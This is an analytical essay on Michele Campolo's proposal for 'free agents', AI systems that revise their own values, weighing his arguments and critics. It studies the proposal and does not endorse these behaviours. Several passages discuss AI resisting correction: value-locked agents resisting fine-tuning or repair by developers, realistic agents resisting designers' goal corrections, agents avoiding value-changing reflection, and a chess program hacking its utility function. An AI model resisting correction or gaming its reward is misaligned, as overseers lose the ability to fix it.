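# Michele Campolo's free agents: AI that forms and revises its own values

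## What Campolo proposes and why

A free agent is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence whose own reasoning can change what it values. Michele Campolo, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what is good, or at least what their makers intend), introduced the term in 2023. He explains the motive for his work with a question. If AI technology had existed in the year 1500, how would someone have built a machine that could tell people that witch hunts are a terrible idea, and convincingly explain why, when many of them were sure of the opposite?

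The usual ways of giving a machine values work badly here. Designers in 1500 who wrote moral rules into a machine would write the rules of their time, and a machine that inferred values from the writing and behaviour around it would infer much the same ones. In *Doing good… best?* (2025), Campolo considers consulting the best ethicists, who may share a bias, or surveying everyone alive. A survey in 1500 might have led to the conclusion that witches exist and that torture is fine. Solving the puzzle seems to require a machine that can examine its initial opinions and drop some of them.

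A free agent would start with some values from its designer, called the initial evaluation. It would then learn about the world, learn to reason, and apply that reasoning to its values as well as to the means of pursuing them. A fixed-metric agent, by contrast, optimises a reward, loss or utility function that its designer sets. It may become extremely good at scoring well, but nothing in its workings lets it change what counts as a good score. Campolo notes in *Free agents* (2023) that fixed-metric optimisation is the usual approach in AI. Campolo wants to replace the metric with "a reflective process analogous to human moral reasoning". "Free" refers only to thought, so a free agent could run as a chatbot that only answers yes or no.

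### How the idea developed

Campolo has a bachelor's degree in mathematics. He did research for four years at CEEALAR, a research residence in England, and now works on his own, publishing on the web forums of the alignment and effective altruism communities. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good.) According to an older profile, his motive is that people could be wrong about what is good, and technology might improve their idea of it as well as help them act on it.

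*Naturalism and AI alignment*, from April 2021, suggested that an agent might become aligned by deriving its preferences from its knowledge of the natural world. The title refers to moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are facts about the natural world and that people can discover them as they discover other such facts. *Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment*, from August 2022, added a practical reason for building "independent AI thinkers", which was that research on them would help malicious people less than research on controlling AI would. *On value in humans, other animals, and AI*, from January 2023, asked how such thinking arises in people. Campolo argued that pleasure and pain teach us to sort things into good or bad for ourselves, and that empathy, generalisation and reflection then lead us to recognise what is good or bad for others.

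*Free agents* followed in December 2023 and proposed a design. The introduction to Campolo's series of posts, *Ongoing project on moral AI*, describes the goal as a philosopher AI that works out ethics and the theory of knowledge for itself and then communicates its beliefs. He writes there that aiming for "safe" or "aligned" AI is "meh" and that aiming for "moral" AI is better. By 2026 he had turned to existing language models, with a procedure he calls independent alignment, and had restated the benefits of his approach for them.

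### Rules and grounds

Campolo starts from the work of the philosopher Mark Hunyadi, whose 2019 essay *Artificial moral agents. Really?* he quotes in both 2023 and 2026. Hunyadi holds that programming ethical principles into a machine makes it "an executor of those specific principles, which is an entirely different thing" from a moral agent. On this view, an action is moral because of its grounds, meaning the whole process that leads up to the decision. Two machines might both refuse to harm a human, one because a rule forbids it and the other because it has worked out why harm is bad. Campolo would call only the second an independent moral agent.

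Hunyadi's distinction settles what to call a machine, but not whether the rule-follower would behave any worse. Someone whose main concern is that AI should not hurt people could accept the distinction and still prefer the rule-follower. Campolo keeps rule-following machines as a fallback in case free agents prove too hard to build. He prefers free agents for practical reasons, and the case for them depends on how good those reasons are.

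### Misuse

In the 2022 argument, Campolo accepts the usual case for alignment research: future AI systems will be very good at achieving their goals, those goals may differ from what the designers wanted, and a machine that nobody controls could therefore cause a catastrophe. Much alignment research responds by making AI easier to control. But Campolo argues that malicious people could use powerful, controllable AI to do great harm or to lock in their own values, and that they too could use techniques for matching an AI's goals to its designer's. So research that reduces the danger from runaway AI increases the danger from malicious people who control AI.

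Campolo does not conclude that control research does more harm than good. Whether it does depends on how likely and how bad each kind of future is. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a long dictatorship, and who doubts that dictators want extinction, has little reason to be persuaded by his argument.

Campolo uses a classification by the philosopher Iason Gabriel to identify which research escapes the problem. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes AI that aligns with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices show they want), ideal preferences, interests and values. Campolo adds independent thinkers to this list. He thinks the argument applies most strongly to instructions, intentions and revealed preferences, because each puts the AI under the control of whoever gives the orders.

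A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that malicious actors could use the most advanced methods available to build their own obedient system and leave out the moral reasoning. Campolo replied that he had made a weaker claim, that research on moral reasoning helps such people less than research on control does. The reader then observed that the benefit appears only if research on moral reasoning displaces research on control, and called this "quite hopeful". The reader seems right, because control research that continues alongside Campolo's remains just as useful to a malicious designer.

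The 2026 statement makes a claim about the machines rather than the research. An AI that understands why an act is bad should refuse to help with it, and if the most capable models all refused, malicious users would have to use weaker ones. Campolo says this requires most leading developers to adopt the method, because a bad actor who already has an obedient, immoral AI would keep using it. It also requires the weaker models to stay too weak to do serious damage.

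Deception is another difficulty. According to *Doing good… best?*, nobody could use such an AI for bad purposes without first convincing it that the bad action is right, which Campolo expects to be very hard if the AI knows enough about the world. In 2026 he allows more plainly for "deception or similar tricks". But someone could deceive the AI about the facts without changing its values. For example, a poisoner could pose as a toxicologist, and an AI with excellent values may well help if it can't check the story.

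Campolo also raises an objection to his own proposal in *Free agents*. Some combinations of initial evaluation and training environment presumably produce free agents that want to do harm or gather power. A malicious actor could try different set-ups until one produced an agent with suitable goals, then deploy many copies. Campolo replies that the actor would struggle to keep the situation under control, since the agents' goals might change and the agents would have to keep valuing harm to others while making an exception for their maker. He notes that totalitarian regimes usually try to limit free thinking, and he expects bad actors to prefer AI that follows instructions.

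This argument is convincing about a would-be dictator, who wants to stay in charge, but less convincing about someone who wants destruction and does not mind being caught up in it. A well-meaning developer also faces the same drift in the AI's values. Campolo conceded in 2022 that his proposal might create bad actors by accident. He guessed that they would be roughly as dangerous as human ones, because they would start without power, would have to compete with other independent thinkers, and would not be superintelligent. But the comparison breaks down because an AI, unlike a human criminal, can run as a thousand copies.

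### Values that resist tampering

Even if people agreed on an ethical code and developers built personal assistants that obeyed it, someone with good technical skills might still get round the code or remove it by fine-tuning (further training that changes a finished model's behaviour). Campolo thinks this weakness exists because the assistant's good conduct does not come from its own moral evaluation. A free agent that behaved morally would act on mutually supporting beliefs based on its experience of the world. He expects that changing such an agent would take a major overhaul, perhaps retraining from scratch.

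Campolo expects this but cites no experiment to support it, and there is some reason for doubt. A free agent needs some mechanism to turn its beliefs about value into action. An attacker might be able to disable that mechanism and train new responses in its place, without changing the agent's web of beliefs. Whether this would be harder than fine-tuning a present-day model depends on how closely the agent's skills are tied to its values in the finished design. Even if an attacker had to retrain the agent fully, that requirement would be more likely to stop a hobbyist than a state.

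Campolo does not include the claim among the benefits he lists in 2026, and it would fit badly with the procedure he describes there, in which a model suggests a change to itself and people then apply it. The change may be as small as a text placed before the user's request, and whoever runs the model can delete that text later.

Campolo admits that resistance to fine-tuning is an engineering drawback, since developers fine-tune models for ordinary reasons too. He accepts this because he wants a system "as difficult as possible to use for bad purposes". The drawback may be larger than he allows. If a free agent reasoned its way to bad values, those values would also rest on beliefs that support one another, and nothing in his account makes benevolent values harder to change than fanatical ones. The resistance that protects a good agent from criminals would then prevent developers from repairing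 this one.

They could limit what the agent is able to do, since freedom of thought does not bring freedom of action, or they could scrap it and train another if they noticed the problem in time. They could also argue with it, which suits the design best because a free agent can revise its values in response to reasons. But arguing works only if the bad values rest on a mistake that the agent can find by reasoning.

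Two of Campolo's replies are in tension. His reply about someone who breeds harmful agents relies on the agents' values being able to drift, while his reply about tampering relies on their values holding firm. Both can be true if a free agent's values change in response to its own reasoning and very little else. In that case, neither reply is worth much until we know where that reasoning tends to lead.

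### Moral uncertainty

Campolo supports the claim that free agents would be cautious by drawing on computer scientist Peter Eckersley's 2018 paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Eckersley believed that dangerous intermediate goals, such as seizing resources or removing opposition, are closely connected with moral certainty, and that an agent unsure of what is right is "much more likely to tolerate the agency of others". He saw the same pattern in human politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. He advised against giving high-stakes systems an objective that ranks every possible outcome in a single order.

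Campolo argues that to function at all, a free agent must learn to reason under uncertainty about ordinary things. It would then apply the same principles to its values and so become morally uncertain. A standard utility maximiser, by contrast, never questions the metric it maximises. In 2026 he said that the approach makes AI recognise the uncertainty in moral reasoning, and he cited a language model's professions of humility as a sign of this recognition.

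Eckersley's argument does not support free agents in particular. He advised that systems should "exhibit uncertainty about the best action in some cases", and a designer can achieve this in a fixed-metric agent by building the uncertainty into its objective, for instance with a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unordered. His political example is also awkward for Campolo. Totalitarians are human beings who learnt to cope with uncertainty about weather and harvests, reflected on what matters, and became certain of their values, so the ability to reason well about risk evidently does not always carry over to one's own values.

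Doubt does not guarantee restraint either. An agent that is unsure between two moral theories might do nothing drastic, or it might weigh the two and act boldly on the result. To be reliably cautious, it needs a further principle, such as requiring more confidence for irreversible acts than for reversible ones. A free agent might discover such a principle, but Campolo's argument does not show that it would.

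### Moral progress

For Campolo, the main attraction of a free agent is that it might improve on our current moral beliefs. He argues that our conception of good may be flawed, as earlier conceptions were, so we should not lock it into our machines. A machine that copies what people now do will repeat their mistakes, but one that reproduces the process of thinking about how to do good might correct some of them. A free agent built today might look "supermoral" to us, as a critic of witch hunts would have looked in 1500. Campolo adds that denying that anything could improve on our current conception amounts to saying that the moral beliefs of people alive today are special, if not perfect.

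Other writers accept the premise but not the remedy. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that cast doubt on moral beliefs by tracing them to evolution, and count these among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing our values. They favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, which gives several moral outlooks a say, over reliance on a single reasoner. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, but denies that we must build AIs we would trust to become dictators of the universe. So one can want AIs to do philosophy well and still want limits on what follows from their conclusions.

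The witch-hunt example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because belief in witches was partly a factual error. A fixed-metric agent that only predicted hailstorms and cattle disease could have exposed that error. The cruelty of the punishments is a better test, because onlookers could see the pain and approved of it anyway. Campolo's 2026 explanation fits that case. He says that torture, witch hunts and the burning of heretics were wrong because they caused a great deal of unnecessary suffering to people who had not consented to it. He suggests the suffering of wild animals as a possible similar blind spot today, since most people do not regard it as a problem to act on.

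Campolo claims a stronger benefit in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023 he says that a free agent's environment and initial evaluation might or might not lead it to moral thinking, and that experiments would have to show which. In 2026 he expects an AI's understanding of ethics and its behaviour to improve as its reasoning improves. He adds that such a model would be almost apolitical, whereas at present a small group of people decides what a model may talk about. He grants that perfect neutrality is impossible, but suggests approaching it by leaving ethical philosophy and politics out of the training data. That would also require a small group of people to decide what counts as ethics or politics.

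A reader of *Doing good… best?* objected that if we do not know the answer to a moral question, we cannot know what an AI able to discover it would conclude, and we probably could not judge whether its conclusion was correct. The reader gave the example of an AI that refuses on moral grounds to open a spaceship's doors. Campolo replies there only that he is not assuming any particular theory of what moral truths are. He gives a better answer in *One more reason for AI capable of independent moral reasoning*, published the same day in August 2025, where he says that a superhuman philosopher would give arguments, and human philosophers would check them and change their minds where the arguments held up.

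That would often work, since checking an argument is easier than inventing it. It would work least well in the case Campolo cares about most, where the audience has a serious moral blind spot and so would struggle to tell a supermoral machine from a mistaken one. The learned men of 1500, for example, would have checked the machine's argument against premises about the Devil that they considered beyond question, and many would have rejected it.

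### Choosing which problems to work on

The last benefit, cause prioritisation, is the main subject of *One more reason*. Campolo thinks that we still know rather little about how much effort AI alignment deserves compared with, say, medical research. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) disagree about the risk of catastrophe, and he suspects that forecasting may be the wrong tool for the question. He proposes pairing an AI that is very good at ethics with one that is very good at planning. The ethical AI must be able to reason without a fixed endpoint, because otherwise it could not reach conclusions that are new to us. In 2026 he gives a more everyday example. Building a hospital where one is needed is obviously better than giving the money to the richest person in the world, but it is less clear how it compares with spending the money on limiting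 future pandemics.

The pairing implies that moral reasoning alone is not enough to set priorities. Much disagreement about priorities is about what will happen and what would help, and being a better moral philosopher doesn't tell you how likely the next pandemic is. The free agent's role is to judge how the outcomes compare once someone else has estimated them.

Campolo considers the objection that we would have to solve alignment before we could trust such an adviser. He replies that a language model with obvious flaws could still be useful to a group of philosophers, and that its flaws would count equally against any other use of it. This seems right for comparing hospitals with pandemic defence. But when the advice is about alignment itself, an AI with bad values would have a motive to report that alignment is overfunded, and the philosophers would need some way to rule out that motive.

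Campolo also sees value in an AI that only confirmed what people already thought, if its design gave it no reason to agree with them. Confirmation is worth much more from an AI that reached its view separately than from a language model that learnt from the same essays as the people it agrees with.

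## How a free agent would work

In *Free agents*, Campolo lists the properties he thinks a free agent needs and illustrates them with a toy model that uses a little mathematics. He does not give code or a full blueprint.

### The toy model

The agent learns a world model, which Campolo represents as a directed graph. Each point in the graph is a state the world can be in, and each arrow is labelled with an action and leads to the state that action brings about. The agent begins with very little of this graph and adds to it by trying actions, much as a child learns that drinking water reduces thirst. This part is standard, since AI researchers often describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a set of states with rules for how actions lead from one to another. Campolo's graph is a simple version in which the agent does not know the whole graph.

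The evaluation is a function *f* that assigns a real number to every state in the graph. The agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers, though it must also explore enough to find new states. The designer chooses the initial *f*. Campolo thinks evolution set the initial *f* in animals by making some experiences feel good and others bad.

The agent also has a workspace and a separate set of mental actions that affect only what is in it. Each state of the world carries some data as a string of ones and zeros. One mental action copies part of that string into the workspace. Others reset a string to zero, add 1 to it, store a result in long-term memory, or compare it with earlier results. Each operation is simple, but together they can compute anything computable, given enough memory and time. Periodically, or when it reaches certain states, the agent stops acting in the world and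 performs only mental actions for a while.

The agent has to learn what its mental actions do, just as it learns what its other actions do. Campolo contrasts this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a rational agent, which gets all its knowledge from a built-in rule for updating probabilities and so has no use for learnt reasoning. A designer who wanted to build in all the reasoning a moral agent needs would have to supply rules for every dilemma it might face. Campolo would accept some built-in rules for efficiency. However, an agent that relied on learning would never learn to reason in a world so simple that reasoning brought no advantage, and it would pursue its initial evaluation for ever.

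Finally, a sequence of mental actions may end in a change to *f* itself, called an evaluation update. The new *f* depends on the old one, on what the agent knows and on how it reasons.

Suppose a friend asks the agent for its opinion of a bad novel the friend has written. The agent values the state that a flattering lie leads to at 5 and the state that an unwelcome truth leads to at 3 (the numbers are invented), so it lies. Later, in its workspace, it considers what the friend was really asking for and concludes that pleasing people by deceiving them is worth less than it had supposed. It lowers the first value to 2 and raises the second to 4, so it tells the truth the next time a friend asks about a manuscript.

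The arrows in the graph have not changed, since the lie still pleases the friend and the truth still stings. Discovering that flattered novelists waste years and then blame the flatterer might also have flipped the agent's choice, but a fixed-metric agent could have made that discovery. A change in the numbers is also not enough to make an agent free. Many ordinary learning systems keep a running estimate of how good each state is and revise it with experience, but they do so to predict a reward that never changes. A free agent's *f* must not be based on a fixed reward of that kind.

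Campolo leaves open exactly how values turn into choices and how the contents of the workspace influence action. The largest gap is in how the agent updates *f*. An agent that can compute anything could in principle compute a better *f*, but the toy model doesn't determine which computation it would run or why the result would replace its current *f*. In a note added in 2025, Campolo writes that he is "a bit unsatisfied" with the toy model because it describes well what a free agent looks like from the outside but leaves many details underspecified. He promises a follow-up for people who want to engineer a free agent.

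### The robot and the yellow shoes

To explain how a belief could come to motivate an agent, Campolo imagines a robot whose programmers give it rules for action, such as ducking when an object flies at its head. For fun, they also give it rules for storing beliefs. If it ever sees yellow, it will believe that yellow is the most important colour and that it should always choose the yellower of two otherwise identical options. At first these beliefs are useless sentences in memory, because only the action rules determine what the robot does.

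The robot also contains a mechanism that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. The mechanism misses many conflicts but eventually detects one. It then saves an action that fits the belief better, forces the robot to take that action when the same situation recurs, and overwrites the old rule so that the new action becomes the default. After many poor clothing choices, the robot goes out on New Year's Eve in yellow shoes instead of red ones.

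Every part of this robot is automatic, but it ends up acting on its beliefs about what matters instead of its original rules. Campolo says the robot would become a free agent if reasoning it had learnt replaced the silly rules that produced its belief about yellow. He compares the mechanism to human attention, and the overwriting to people suppressing a habit and forming a new one when they feel a conflict between their conduct and their values.

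The robot shows that beliefs can govern action without anything mysterious being involved. However, its programmers decided in advance that when a belief and an action conflicted, the action would change. They could as easily have made the robot change the belief to suit the action, as people also do, so that it kept its red shoes and dropped its belief about yellow.

### Why let one's values change?

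An agent that can foresee an evaluation update might object to it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a rational agent would change its own goals. In the paper's model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each step, giving less weight to later steps.

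Such an agent's behaviour depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make its utility always 1, after which it has no reason to win at chess. An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but fails to predict that a modification will change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how its modified self would act. It leaves the bug alone because a modified self that gave every move the maximum score would win fewer games.

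The general result is that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is realistic in this sense. The theorem showing that it is harmless for realistic agents assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the record of its past modifications. Under these assumptions, each action the agent takes is as good by its original utility function as the action its initial policy would have chosen, whatever policy it later adopts. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, and the rewritten policy may be bad in situations the agent never reaches.

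"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's starting values, which a free agent is supposed to outgrow. Before it changes its mind, the agent with the novelist friend values the lie at 5 and the truth at 3. If it foresees that an afternoon of reflection will make it truthful, it foresees a loss of 2 every time a friend shows it a bad novel, so by its present values it should skip the reflection. Everitt and colleagues list similar drawbacks of realistic agents. Such an agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal, and an agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns may want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

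Campolo considers a more general form of this worry in *Free agents*, that an agent could extract information about morality from its environment and still have no incentive to update its evaluation. One of his two answers is simply to assume that the agent will form beliefs about value, which by definition make it update its evaluation to match. He admits that this takes for granted the incentive that is supposedly missing. In defence of the assumption, he says that some facts, such as the existence of extreme suffering, seem to motivate some complex agents by themselves.

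This is consistent with the theorem, which covers changes that an agent selects for their expected utility. In Campolo's version the agent doesn't choose the update, just as someone who reads about a massacre doesn't choose to be appalled. But an agent that foresees the update could still avoid the thoughts that trigger it, much as many people who eat meat would rather not watch a film about slaughterhouses.

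In his other answer, Campolo defines a belief about value as one that comes with a further belief that acting in line with it is more reasonable, or less inconsistent, than acting against it. The designer then adds a mechanism like the robot's. Campolo argues that the agent would have no incentive to remove the mechanism unless keeping it conflicted strongly with the initial evaluation. He concedes that an agent with an added mechanism may not be "100% free", but he cares more about whether it behaves ethically than whether it is perfectly free.

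The exception he allows covers the case that Everitt and colleagues analyse. Any update that makes future choices worse by current standards conflicts with the current evaluation, and a realistic agent would act on even a small conflict. Believing that consistency is reasonable does not help unless the agent also cares about being reasonable. A designer could make it care by having the initial evaluation give more than 2 points to acting on one's considered judgement. The truth would then score higher than the lie even by the old values, and the agent would welcome the reflection. Such an agent also falls outside the theorem, because its utility depends on how it came to act as it does, not only on what happens in the world. But its openness to change would then be a value that the designer put there, and something would have to stop the agent from reasoning it away.

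Whether a free agent would keep revising its values depends largely on how closely it resembles the ideal planner of the theorem. People do not evaluate every train of thought by its effect on their present goals, which may be part of why they change their minds about what matters. Everitt and colleagues suggest that agents may get closer to perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. If so, a free agent would find it easiest to revise its values while it was still bad at foreseeing the results, and it might later protect the values it had by then.

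### A language model that proposes its own replacement

Campolo added another example after feedback on a draft of *Free agents*. Developers train a language model by minimising a loss function *L*, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. They then tell the model what it is and how it came about, show it *L*, and ask which loss function would produce a model with more moral outputs. If the answer is reasonable, they train a new model on the proposed function, ask it the same question, and so on.

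If we treat the model and the human as one agent, that agent has used its reasoning to replace its objective. The example also avoids the problem of motivation because the model only has to answer a question, and people make the change. Campolo says the outcome of many rounds will depend on the first model, its training data and the prompt. His intuition is that a first model with human-level intelligence would be enough to eventually produce a "supermoral" agent. When he wrote this in 2023, language models could not answer the question about loss functions, but he thought they might already give useful answers to an easier one about their whole training process.

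One reader questioned in what sense such an agent is free. The reader argued that an agent that can modify the program it uses to assign numbers to states of the world still has such a program. It seems to differ from an ordinary utility maximiser only in that it is hard to predict how the program will change. The reader cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that "randomisation" is a name for processes that are too hard to model. The reader also said that the proposal merely replaces the search for a safe utility function with the search for a process that learns one, and that many alignment researchers are already looking for such a process.

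Campolo replied that one can in theory describe the repeated retraining as optimising a single fixed utility function, just as one can describe everything as following the laws of physics. He thinks it may be more useful to describe it in terms of changing utility functions, because the other description loses too much information. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives the highest score when the latest action is the one the policy would choose. This supports Campolo's view, because a description that fits every such agent can't show that two of them are alike.

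Learning a bad rule of inference would also affect the two agents differently. A fixed-metric agent will become worse at getting a good score, while a free agent may start pursuing something else. The reader's last point is harder to answer, because a process that produces goals needs as much checking as a goal does. Campolo suggests a particular process, in which the agent uses its own general reasoning to produce its goals.

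### One number for each state

Another reader was puzzled that the toy agent has only one graph of the world and one *f*, with a single value for each state, which leaves no room for uncertainty. The reader wanted the agent to assign probabilities to many possible world models and versions of *f*, revise those probabilities as evidence came in, and act cautiously while important questions were still open. The reader also noticed that *f* assigns values to states of the world, not acts, which seems to build in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, before the agent has been able to think about it.

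Campolo replied that the toy model is only indicative, that real free agents would be more complex, and that readers who find the model unhelpful can ignore it and read the prose. He said that no agent can be free of all bias, and that this one could still develop a world model and an *f* that reflected the view that value belongs to actions. This reply deals fairly well with the worry about outcomes, because a state can include the fact that the agent has just told a lie, and *f* can give that state a low value no matter how happy the friend is.

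The reply is weaker on uncertainty, which matters more because Campolo counts moral uncertainty among the safety benefits of his design. Suppose the agent gives even odds to two moral theories, and a state is worth 10 under one and −4 under the other. The average is 3, the same value the agent would give a state worth 3 under both. If only *f* drives action, the agent will treat the gamble and the safe option alike. The agent could record its doubts in the workspace, but it would need some mechanism for those doubts to affect its choices. The reader acknowledged that the alternative also has a difficulty, since it needs some account of what counts as evidence for one *f* over another. Campolo suggested that an agent without access to any moral ground truth might have to rely on human intuitions, as the most reliable ones available.

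### From wanton to moral agent

In 2026 Campolo proposed a different model, which starts from the forces that move an agent and doesn't use a map of valued states. It uses the idea of a wanton from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A wanton acts on its desires but has no preference about which desire should move it. Frankfurt counted very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons. An adult on a diet, by contrast, may want to be moved by her desire for health rather than her desire for cake.

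Reflexes, habits, emotions and other forces push on Campolo's wanton at once. Each force is a vector with one number for each available action, giving the strength of the push towards that action. The wanton adds up the vectors and takes the action with the largest total. One of the forces is what seems worthwhile to the wanton, and this is the force that reasoning affects.

Suppose the first number stands for the flattering lie and the second for the unwelcome truth. Habit and emotion sum to (4, 1). Reasoning adds (0, 2), which gives (4, 3), and the agent lies. After more thought, reasoning adds (0, 5) instead, which gives (4, 6), and the agent tells the truth, although the forces from habit and emotion have not changed. By Campolo's definition, reasoning is the main cause of an action when removing it would change the action and removing any other force would not. Reasoning is therefore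 the main cause of the truth-telling but not of the earlier lie.

This model handles motivation better than the 2023 one did. Reasoning has some influence on the wanton's behavior from the start, because an animal does better if it can plan. Campolo describes a hungry mammal that is searching a maze for food and stops to drink when it finds water, even though its hunger is stronger than its thirst. The wanton also has no single utility function to protect, so the theorem about realistic agents does not directly apply to it. But the mammal's reasoning serves its own needs, so the example doesn't show that conclusions about the suffering of strangers would motivate an agent in the same way. Campolo does not yet have a formal account of this kind of reasoning or of how the agent learns it. As a rough stand-in, he suggests a language model that reads a description of the wanton's situation and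 outputs the vector.

He then describes how the wanton might come to endorse being moved by reasoning. Eventually it reasons about itself and notices that various forces determine its actions, and that it would sometimes act differently if it reasoned differently. It asks whether it could be wrong about what seems worth doing, and whether acting on what seems worth doing is itself worth doing. Campolo expects these questions to arise because exploratory thinking is useful in many other tasks. The wanton answers them with rules of thumb it learnt in those tasks, such as how to notice uncertainty and when to keep thinking to reduce it.

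Campolo sees two routes from there to endorsement, and the agent may take both. It may compare ways of working out what is worth doing, prefer the more reliable ones, and conclude that being driven by habit or emotion is much like relying on bad reasoning. Or it may consider that some things, such as extreme suffering, may be bad in themselves. If they are, acting accordingly seems better than ignoring them, and if nothing has value in itself, no preference about how to act seems important by comparison. Either way, the agent comes to want to be moved by reliable reasoning, so it is no longer a wanton.

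Wanting this is not enough to make it happen. If habit pushed (10, 0), the agent could sincerely endorse its reasoning and still keep lying, like a smoker who wants to quit. To prevent this, a designer would need to let the endorsement give reasoning more force, or add something like the robot's mechanism for overwriting old rules.

For the moral step, Campolo openly assumes that the wanton belongs to a class of agents that, after enough learning and reasoning, agree on what is most worth doing, and that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things they agree on. He argues for this elsewhere. Several other steps rest on what he expects or finds intuitive. He says the account need only be approximately right, since an agent might reach the same conclusion by another path, and designers could direct its attention to the right questions if it did not get there on its own.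 He also thinks the account describes what happens in some people, especially ethical philosophers.

The moral assumption also supports the endorsement. Campolo calls the agent's reasoning at least somewhat reliable because it is general and because the agent knows enough to have concluded that suffering matters. But an agent that had reasoned its way to valuing conquest could compare its reasoning with its habits and emotions in the same way, judge the reasoning more reliable, and endorse being moved by it.

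## Would such an agent arrive at good values?

Campolo expects free agents to agree about values to some extent, but he does not know how much they would agree or what starting conditions this would require. In *Free agents* he looks for a position between two claims he considers too simple. One is that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. The other is that the values of intelligent agents are completely arbitrary, so that an agent that wants to improve the world need not differ in any interesting way from one that cares only about cuddling elephants.

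### Intelligence and goals

Many clever people have done atrocious things, and making a cruel person much cleverer would probably not make them kind. Campolo therefore weakens the claim that intelligence brings goodness. He suggests that there may be a property, a kind of wisdom, that grows with intelligence in a certain class of agents and makes them more likely to behave ethically. This weaker claim is hard to refute, mainly because he doesn't specify the property or the class.

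Campolo argues against the claim that values are arbitrary by imagining a robot whose brain closely resembles a human one. It feels pleasure, pain and empathy, and has gone through school. Nobody would expect it to care only about cuddling elephants. An engineer could add a mechanism that overrides everything except elephant recognition and a few movements, but this would discard most of the robot's thinking. Campolo concludes that an agent's internal structure is connected with its values. That seems right, but his robot starts with human feelings and biases, so the example is weak evidence about an agent that has neither.

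Campolo replaces the claim about arbitrariness with a weaker one, that someone could build an intelligent agent with any given goal. This is roughly the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Campolo points out that, by Bostrom's account, the thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them. An agent could be superb at planning without understanding those facts.

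The thesis is about which agents someone could build, so we cannot use it to predict where a free agent's reasoning would lead. But it means that a developer cannot rely on intelligence alone to produce good values.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects the thesis in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). As Campolo reports it, Totschnig argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects both how it interprets a goal and whether it considers the goal valid, so a general intelligence must use the same mechanism to choose goals as to learn about the world. In Campolo's terms, every fully general intelligence would have to be a free agent. Campolo finds this claim harder to defend than his own weakened claims, because it implies that nobody could build a general intelligence with any other design.

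Even if Totschnig is right, the agent's goals need not be good. In *The Problem of Superintelligence* (2019), he says that a superintelligence would discover objective moral facts if there were any. If human values are instead a product of human evolution, a machine with a different history might develop quite different ones. If all value is arbitrary, the machine might adopt a goal at random or do nothing.

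### How people begin to think morally

Campolo bases his hopes for free agents partly on how people develop. People notice patterns in their own behaviour and realise they could have pursued other goals. It is then natural to ask whether some goals matter more than others, or whether anything is worth doing at all. Campolo believes moral thinking starts with these questions. He also draws on Tse's *Symbolic Thought and the Evolution of Human Morality* (2008), which traces morality to the human capacity for symbols and abstract categories.

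People answer the questions differently, but many conclude that conscious experience has value, and Campolo doubts that any ethicist ever recommended maximum suffering for everyone. He attributes this agreement to shared evolved biases, such as empathy, and to principles of reasoning that people learn from living in the same world. A free agent could learn the same principles but might not have the empathy, so we can't tell from humans how much of the agreement would remain.

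The agent's surroundings matter too. A being whose experiences all felt neutral might never form the concepts of good and bad. Campolo describes a man raised in a dogmatic cult that censors outside ideas and distorts even his reasoning, so that he believes he is immune to fallacies. A free agent with that upbringing would hardly think independently.

To encourage moral thinking, Campolo suggests drawing the agent's attention to its own behaviour, teaching it the ethical literature and asking it what matters. A reader wondered whether people simply start thinking morally when someone tells them that an act is bad. Campolo answered that he had not excluded social interaction from the agent's environment. But the more the designers teach the agent, the harder it is to tell whether it worked out a value itself or absorbed it from the teaching.

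### The argument from knowledge

In August 2025 Campolo defended the much bolder claim that any conscious agent will act morally if it knows enough. More exactly, for every conscious agent there is some body of knowledge that would make that agent act morally. This knowledge could differ between agents. The exact version also allows that an agent might stop acting morally after learning more, which the informal version seems to exclude.

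A conscious agent, in Campolo's sense, has experiences that can feel good or bad, and it can roughly distinguish its own actions from what happens to it. Knowledge comes from experience and from reasoning about experience, so it includes knowing what pain feels like. To act morally, an agent must take others' experiences into account, favour good ones over bad ones and be fairly impartial about whose they are. Campolo sets this standard low, mostly requiring the agent to avoid what almost everyone would call very bad. The agent must also act this way because it has concluded by its own reasoning that doing so matters, so a four-year-old who behaves well only because she can't bear to see her parents upset is not acting morally in this sense.

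The argument begins with an agent that pursues reward. True beliefs are usually more useful than false ones, so the agent learns which ways of gaining knowledge are reliable and learns to act on the results. Campolo calls such an agent rational.

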